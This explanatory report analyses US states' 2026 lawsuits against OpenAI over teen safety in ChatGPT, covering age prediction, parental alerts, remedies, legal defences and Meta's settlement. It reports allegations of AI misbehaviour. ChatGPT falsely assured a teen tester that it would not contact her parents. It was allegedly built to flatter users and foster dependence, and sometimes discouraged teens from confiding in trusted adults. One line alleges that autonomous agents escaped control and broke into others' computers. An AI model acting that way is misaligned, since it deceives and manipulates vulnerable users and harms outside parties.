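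### Teenagers whom OpenAI takes for adults

The institute also tested whether age prediction would move a teenager out of the adult version. Its testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. They discussed puberty, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but none of the accounts were switched to ChatGPT for Teens.

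OpenAI told Fried that age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks. The software might therefore have moved the accounts after the seven-day test ended, but the test does show that a child can spend a week in the adult version while giving many clues to their age, and that telling ChatGPT they are 13 may not move them promptly. Fowler, who worked on the test, argued in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that OpenAI should either identify teenagers much faster or check ages more strictly before giving them access.

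One mention of being 13 may not be enough to act on, since an adult might be writing a story or asking on a child's behalf. But repeated statements, supported by a week of questions about middle school, seem enough to justify switching on the teenage settings until the user proves through the existing age check that they are an adult.

OpenAI also said that users get some extra protection while the software is assessing their age, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. This is hard to reconcile with its January statement that it applies the teenage settings by default when it doesn't have enough information about a user's age. That statement may have referred only to accounts the software had already assessed. A state investigating deception would want to know which accounts it covered and whether parents could have understood that.

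### What parents should be told

The case for alerting parents about eating disorders is strong. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that fewer than 20% of people with an eating disorder report ever getting specific treatment for it. One of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on parents, so parents need to know about the illness.

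OpenAI has to be selective about alerting families, though. Fitzsimmons-Craft cited a 2023 meta-analysis in which 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. At that rate, a million teenagers with linked accounts would include 220,000 who screened positive. If one in a hundred of them discussed disordered eating with ChatGPT in a given week, reviewers would have 2,200 conversations to assess. Alerting every family would frighten many parents whose children were in no immediate danger.

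A teenager who expects ChatGPT to report her may also stop confiding in it, or use it without logging in. Her parents would then get no alert, and she might not get the advice to see a doctor. Giving parents full transcripts would make this more likely and expose things unrelated to her safety, such as a friend's secret or questions about her sexuality. OpenAI's compromise of telling parents about the danger but not what the teenager wrote seems about right. Adding the date and time would make an alert more useful with little loss of privacy.

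Alerting an abusive parent could put a teenager at risk. One of the teenagers the institute invented was a 14-year-old girl with an abusive father. Adults can choose a "Trusted Contact" whom OpenAI may notify if the user seems to be at risk of suicide, but teenagers can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Letting them add an aunt or another trusted adult would help. Golin wanted OpenAI to try the eating-disorder alerts on a smaller group first and find out whether they left teenagers better off. That would be more informative than counting how many alerts were accurate.

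Teenagers have less privacy from OpenAI than from their parents. Company staff may read conversations that the software flags, and the institute found that OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' chats unless the parent or teenager opts out. The finding matches the more recent of OpenAI's two conflicting help pages. As OpenAI had promised, the testers saw no advertisements on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, but ChatGPT often recommended products, with prices and links to buy them.

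Teenagers need to know what OpenAI will tell their parents before they confide in ChatGPT. On 17 September, ChatGPT told a tester that it would not contact her parents, although she was using a 16-year-old's linked account with alerts turned on. BrightCanary's tester had received similar assurances from the earlier version. The false promise is less likely to be a fluke because two testers received it, and this would strengthen a state's deception claim.

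## October to December 2026: more states sue

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Oregon sued on 17 November, bringing the total to ten states, including Florida. None had yet proved its allegations.

The eight October suits were a joint effort. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. An allegation that appears in all eight is therefore no better supported than if one state had made it.

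Arizona's Kris Mayes is the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general, which gives the group "a notable partisan cast", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, is also a Democrat.

### Why each state sued on its own

Four of the attorneys general announced their suits together at the Iowa Capitol. Iowa's Brenna Bird said that suing separately let each state use its own consumer protection law. Nebraska's Mike Hilgers wanted a jury in his state to decide what harm Nebraskans had suffered. Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the 150 or more bills on the subject had not had a committee vote, according to Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*.

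Separate suits also make it harder for OpenAI to win everywhere. If ten states each had a one-in-five chance and their cases were independent, at least one would win about 89% of the time. The true figure is lower because the October states share a legal theory, so a flaw in it could defeat all eight suits. But a judge in Iowa does not have to follow a ruling from Idaho, and OpenAI must answer demands for evidence in every court.

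The drawback is that judges may disagree about the same safeguard. If one judge ordered OpenAI to tell parents more and another found the current alerts adequate, the company would have to run different versions of ChatGPT in different states or follow the stricter rule everywhere.

### The theory the states share

The states first challenge what OpenAI told parents about safety. Nebraska accuses the company of misleading people into believing ChatGPT is a safe tool "that puts safety first", according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), a local radio station's version of the state's announcement. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also treat less obvious things as assurances of safety, including the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, OpenAI's nonprofit status, and a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it broke.

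The age rating is probably the most useful of these, because a parent sees it when deciding whether to let a child install the app. A state could check the promise about computing power against OpenAI's records, but would struggle to show that it was material, since few parents can have chosen ChatGPT because of it.

The states also argue that OpenAI knew of the problems. They cite whistleblowers and other internal critics, and accuse the company of rushing from one model to the next without enough testing. Iowa also cites lawsuits by families. Such a lawsuit shows that OpenAI had heard of an alleged problem by the date it was served, but not that the family's claims are true.

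In many states a misleading statement can be deceptive even if the company believed it, so what the company knew matters most for penalties, which often depend on whether a violation was wilful. Bird quoted Sam Altman's recent remark to Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark is weak evidence of deception, though a jury might dislike it, because Altman was openly acknowledging that the product has downsides. The legal test for unfairness also weighs harms against benefits.

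In the third part of their theory, the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate human emotion so that people would trust it, keep using it and become dependent on it. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

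Arizona's allegation is serious, and Adam Raine's chat records may support it. But in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, most replies to teenagers in crisis encouraged them to talk to a trusted adult. Arizona would need to show that replies discouraging this were more than an occasional failure, or that OpenAI knew about the failures and did not fix them.

The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting and using children's data without proper consent, and of doing too little to find out which users are children. Florida made a similar claim in June.

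The states also accuse OpenAI of losing control of autonomous AI agents, some of which broke into other organisations' computers.

### What differs from state to state

| State | Court | What stands out in reports of the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Maricopa County Superior Court | Claim that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from confiding in people |
| Arkansas | Faulkner County Circuit Court | Claim about data from teenagers and children |
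| Idaho | Ada County District Court | Emphasis on irreparable harm to the whole public |
| Iowa | Polk County District Court | Use of families' lawsuits; a separate count about AI agents |
| Kansas | Shawnee County District Court | Nothing distinctive |
| Montana | Lewis and Clark County District Court | Claims under state privacy law |
| Nebraska | Buffalo County District Court | Claim under a law on designing online services for children |
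| Oregon | Multnomah County Circuit Court | Criticism of ChatGPT for Teens; damages of at least $2.035 billion |
| West Virginia | Mason County Circuit Court | Nothing distinctive |

West Virginia mainly accuses OpenAI of endangering children, deceiving parents and breaking consumer protection law, according to *McCuskey, other AGs sue OpenAI for deceiving about safety* (Dickerson, 2026). This summary would also fit most of the other suits.

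Nebraska's claim under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act is more unusual. Laws of this type regulate the features of a service, so the state may be able to win without proving that OpenAI misled anyone. But they are vulnerable to free speech challenges, and a federal judge blocked California's version on those grounds in 2023 and again in 2025.

No state is known to have made a separate claim on behalf of seniors or to have asked for extra penalties for harm to them. This is a little surprising, because the states complain of dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, both of which could easily harm a retired person, and Arkansas, Iowa and Kansas have laws that add a penalty when a company deceives older consumers. The states' lawyers may have lacked cases to cite, since the best-known lawsuits against OpenAI are about teenagers and younger adults. The documents that New York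 demanded may contain evidence about older users, but the October states may not have seen them.

### Remedies

The states that sued in October want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. They also want OpenAI to delete data and to face limits on developing self-improving AI models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*.

Deleting a child's stored conversations is straightforward, but removing their influence from any model OpenAI has already trained on them is much harder and might mean training the model again. The FTC's 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, is a precedent for such a remedy. It required the company to destroy any algorithms it had built on data collected illegally from children. OpenAI would fight a similar order because its main models cost far more to replace than WW's software.

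Like Florida, the states also allege a public nuisance. This claim is attractive because a court may order a company to pay for repairing the damage, for example by funding treatment. But courts disagree about whether nuisance law covers the sale of a product. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court ruled that it did not, and threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. The case against OpenAI looks harder, because harm from a chatbot is more difficult to count than opioid overdoses.

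### Oregon's $2.035 billion

Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion in damages. It is also seeking a separate civil penalty for each wilful violation of its Unlawful Trade Practices Act, according to *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work* (Megaw, 2026). That law allows up to $25,000 per violation, so 10,000 violations could add $250 million.

It is unclear how Oregon arrived at its figure, though the number is so precise that the state probably calculated it. It is also unclear whose losses the figure covers. Megaw reports that the state itself has suffered financial harm and expects further expenses, while OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) describes the money as compensation for Oregonians. The state would have to prove the two kinds of loss differently. Its own costs might include treating teenagers in public hospitals or hiring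 school counsellors, and consumers' losses might include subscription fees or medical bills.

Oregon says in its complaint that ChatGPT has hundreds of thousands of users in the state. If there are 500,000, the claim comes to $4,070 per user. If one in eight is a minor and the money is for harm to minors alone, it comes to about $32,600 per minor. Most of those minors presumably use ChatGPT without serious trouble, so nearly all the damages would have to come from a small number of very costly cases or from broad public spending.

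Rayfield told OPB that incidents across the country, rather than a specific one in Oregon, had led to the suit. This matters little for a deception claim, because OpenAI made the same assurances to parents in Oregon as elsewhere. But it weakens a claim for $2 billion in damages, which requires evidence of losses in Oregon and a way to separate losses caused by ChatGPT from those caused by teenagers' other problems.

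Oregon's 53-page complaint alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm that a parent has given permission for a minor to use ChatGPT, although its terms require that permission. This allegation needs much less proof than the rest of the complaint, and OpenAI's records should show what it does to confirm permission. Oregon also wants stronger age checks, clearer warnings about emotional dependence and other risks, and parental controls that work as OpenAI promised.

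### The alerts that parents did not receive

Oregon is the only one of the ten states known to have built its case around ChatGPT for Teens. AsiaOne reported that all the incidents in the October complaints may predate the version's launch in August, though the states maintained that the new version was not clearly safer. Oregon's approach is better suited to winning a court order, since judges want to know what a company is doing wrong now.

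In *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of lying to parents about safety. The department alleges that the stronger safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens are easy to bypass, and that the new version did not alert parents when a young user raised suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or other mental health problems.

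The claim about alerts appears to be based on the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, which the state cites, so it does not independently confirm them. "Did not alert parents" is accurate for the institute's new accounts but too broad for the product as a whole, because the testers received two alerts after the launch on accounts they had used for longer.

Oregon may have a stronger argument about what OpenAI told parents about the alerts. A mother who linked her account to her son's in August because she was already worried about him might reasonably have assumed that the alerts worked immediately, since OpenAI's help page did not yet mention the three-hour delay. Oregon could make that argument without knowing how often alerts fail.

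The state could demand OpenAI's records of flagged conversations and alerts to establish the failure rate. A random sample of unflagged conversations would be even more useful, because the records would not include conversations that should have led to an alert but were never flagged.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT had "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lacked. It added that no system could be perfect and cited its parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to a user's age. OpenAI may well do more for teenagers than many of its competitors, but that does not answer a charge of deception, because a company can have the best alerts in the industry and still mislead parents about how well they work.

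OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

The first figure does not measure how many teenagers also confide in ChatGPT. The nine in ten could include a girl who asks about photosynthesis and later about her loneliness, and the Raines say that Adam began with homework. OpenAI could easily publish the share of teenagers who discuss their feelings or relationships with ChatGPT, which would be more relevant.

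The average suggests that the typical teenager doesn't spend long on ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how much the teenagers at risk use it. Suppose that 95 teenagers out of 100 use ChatGPT for eight minutes a day and the other five use it for 128 minutes. The average is 14 minutes, which fits OpenAI's statement, but one in 20 uses it for more than two hours a day. Among 100 million teenage users, that would be five million people.

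Laura Zimmerman, who directs research on young people and AI at Common Sense Media, also objected in AsiaOne that 15 minutes is enough to affect how a teenager develops, because ChatGPT can do a pupil's homework in seconds. She questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers or children. Those it mistakes for adults may be missing from both figures. They could include many of the heaviest users, since teenagers who want fewer restrictions have a reason to lie about their age.

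OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wanted to work with states on "pragmatic AI policies that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". A good argument for this is that if a court kept minors off ChatGPT alone, many would move to another chatbot, possibly one with no alerts or age prediction. But a consumer protection suit can bind only the company it names, and an attorney general who waited for industry-wide rules might wait for years. OpenAI's wish for such rules also has no bearing on whether its past statements were true.

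### Section 230, free speech and causation

Section 230 is probably OpenAI's weakest defence. This federal law stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". But a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information counts as a provider itself, and ChatGPT writes its own replies.

OpenAI could argue that the substance of a reply comes from the user's prompt and the text on which it trained the model. That argument has some force when ChatGPT quotes a web page, but much less when it composes a sympathetic message to a particular boy. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have said that it was not meant to protect generative AI, but courts interpret the words of a law and do not have to accept its drafters' later opinions. Even if the defence succeeded for ChatGPT's replies, it would not cover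 OpenAI's own promises to parents or its collection of children's data.

Free speech is a more serious defence, though again not for the safety claims, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Whether it protects a chatbot's replies is unsettled. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother's suit against the maker of Character.AI go ahead and declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. State judges don't have to follow that ruling. OpenAI could also argue that its users have a right to receive information, whoever the speaker is.

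The defence is strongest against an order specifying which subjects ChatGPT may discuss with a 16-year-old, because OpenAI could object that the state was restricting speech based on its content. The company would have much more trouble objecting to an order to deliver alerts as promised, or to get a parent's consent before collecting a young child's data. States that want quick results might do well to ask for orders like these first.

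Causation matters most for damages and the public nuisance claims, which require a link between ChatGPT and actual harm. OpenAI can raise the same doubts about that link as in the families' suits. A state might try to show a wider effect by comparing hospital visits for self-harm in places where more teenagers use ChatGPT with those in places where fewer do. But those places will differ in many other ways, and use of ChatGPT spread almost everywhere within a few years, so the state may not learn much from the comparison.

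### Meta's $18 billion settlement

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settled claims by nearly every state. It is the obvious model for the suits against OpenAI, in which states are again using consumer protection law to argue that a company built a product to hold young people's attention, told parents it was safe and collected children's data.

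The settlement shows that attorneys general can win product changes as well as money. It also shows the limits of suing one company at a time, because Meta's competitors did not have to adopt the measures. Meta quickly urged them to do so. OpenAI has made a similar call for industry-wide rules, but did so before agreeing to anything.

The comparison is weaker in other ways too. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, so the company could settle with most of the country in one agreement. The eight October states have about 24 million residents, or 7% of the US population. If states shared $18 billion in proportion to population, those eight would receive about $1.3 billion, which is less than Oregon alone is seeking from OpenAI. Oregon's own share would be about $226 million, a ninth of its claim.

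Meta also settled during a trial, after nearly three years of litigation and after juries in California and New Mexico had found against it. OpenAI has faced no comparable verdict. At the same pace, the October suits would end in August 2029, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced today's models several times. An agreement about how one version of ChatGPT behaves would have little effect by then, so the states would need terms that also apply to new models, such as outside audits or limits on how many minors the company may mistake for adults.

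Changing a social media app is also simpler in some ways. Meta can switch off notifications at night, and anyone with a teenager's account can check that it has. OpenAI can switch off ChatGPT at night too, but it has to train sycophancy out of the model and test whether the training worked, and a reply that is right for one teenager may be wrong for another.

In one respect, the states have better evidence against OpenAI than they had against Meta. It is hard to show what hundreds of short videos did to a girl's mood, but a chat record contains exactly what ChatGPT told her. If OpenAI's files contain many conversations like the worst ones in the families' suits, the company may prefer to settle before a jury reads them.

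### The June investigation in December

By early December 2026, the coalition behind New York's subpoena had not announced any findings or an end to its investigation. New York, California and Colorado, which press reports named among its leaders, were not known to have sued.

Members of the investigation can sue alone, so the ten states' suits do not mean that it has broken up. It is not public whether any of those states is a member. West Virginia may be the most likely to be one, because it helped lead the December 2025 letter to OpenAI and other companies.

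Nearly all the evidence that reporters have described in the nine newer suits is public: whistleblowers' statements, families' lawsuits, OpenAI's own admissions and Common Sense Media's tests. The states may not have seen the documents OpenAI gave to New York, or they may have seen them and agreed to keep them confidential, as Kentucky did with some of Character.AI's documents. Long redacted passages in the complaints would suggest that they had seen them.

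By waiting, New York and its partners can see how judges elsewhere respond to section 230 and free speech arguments before choosing their own claims. But minors may be harmed in the meantime, and some states set deadlines for suing over older conduct.

OpenAI would gain little by paying ten states if dozens of others could still sue, so any settlement on the scale of Meta's would probably have to include the states behind the June subpoena.
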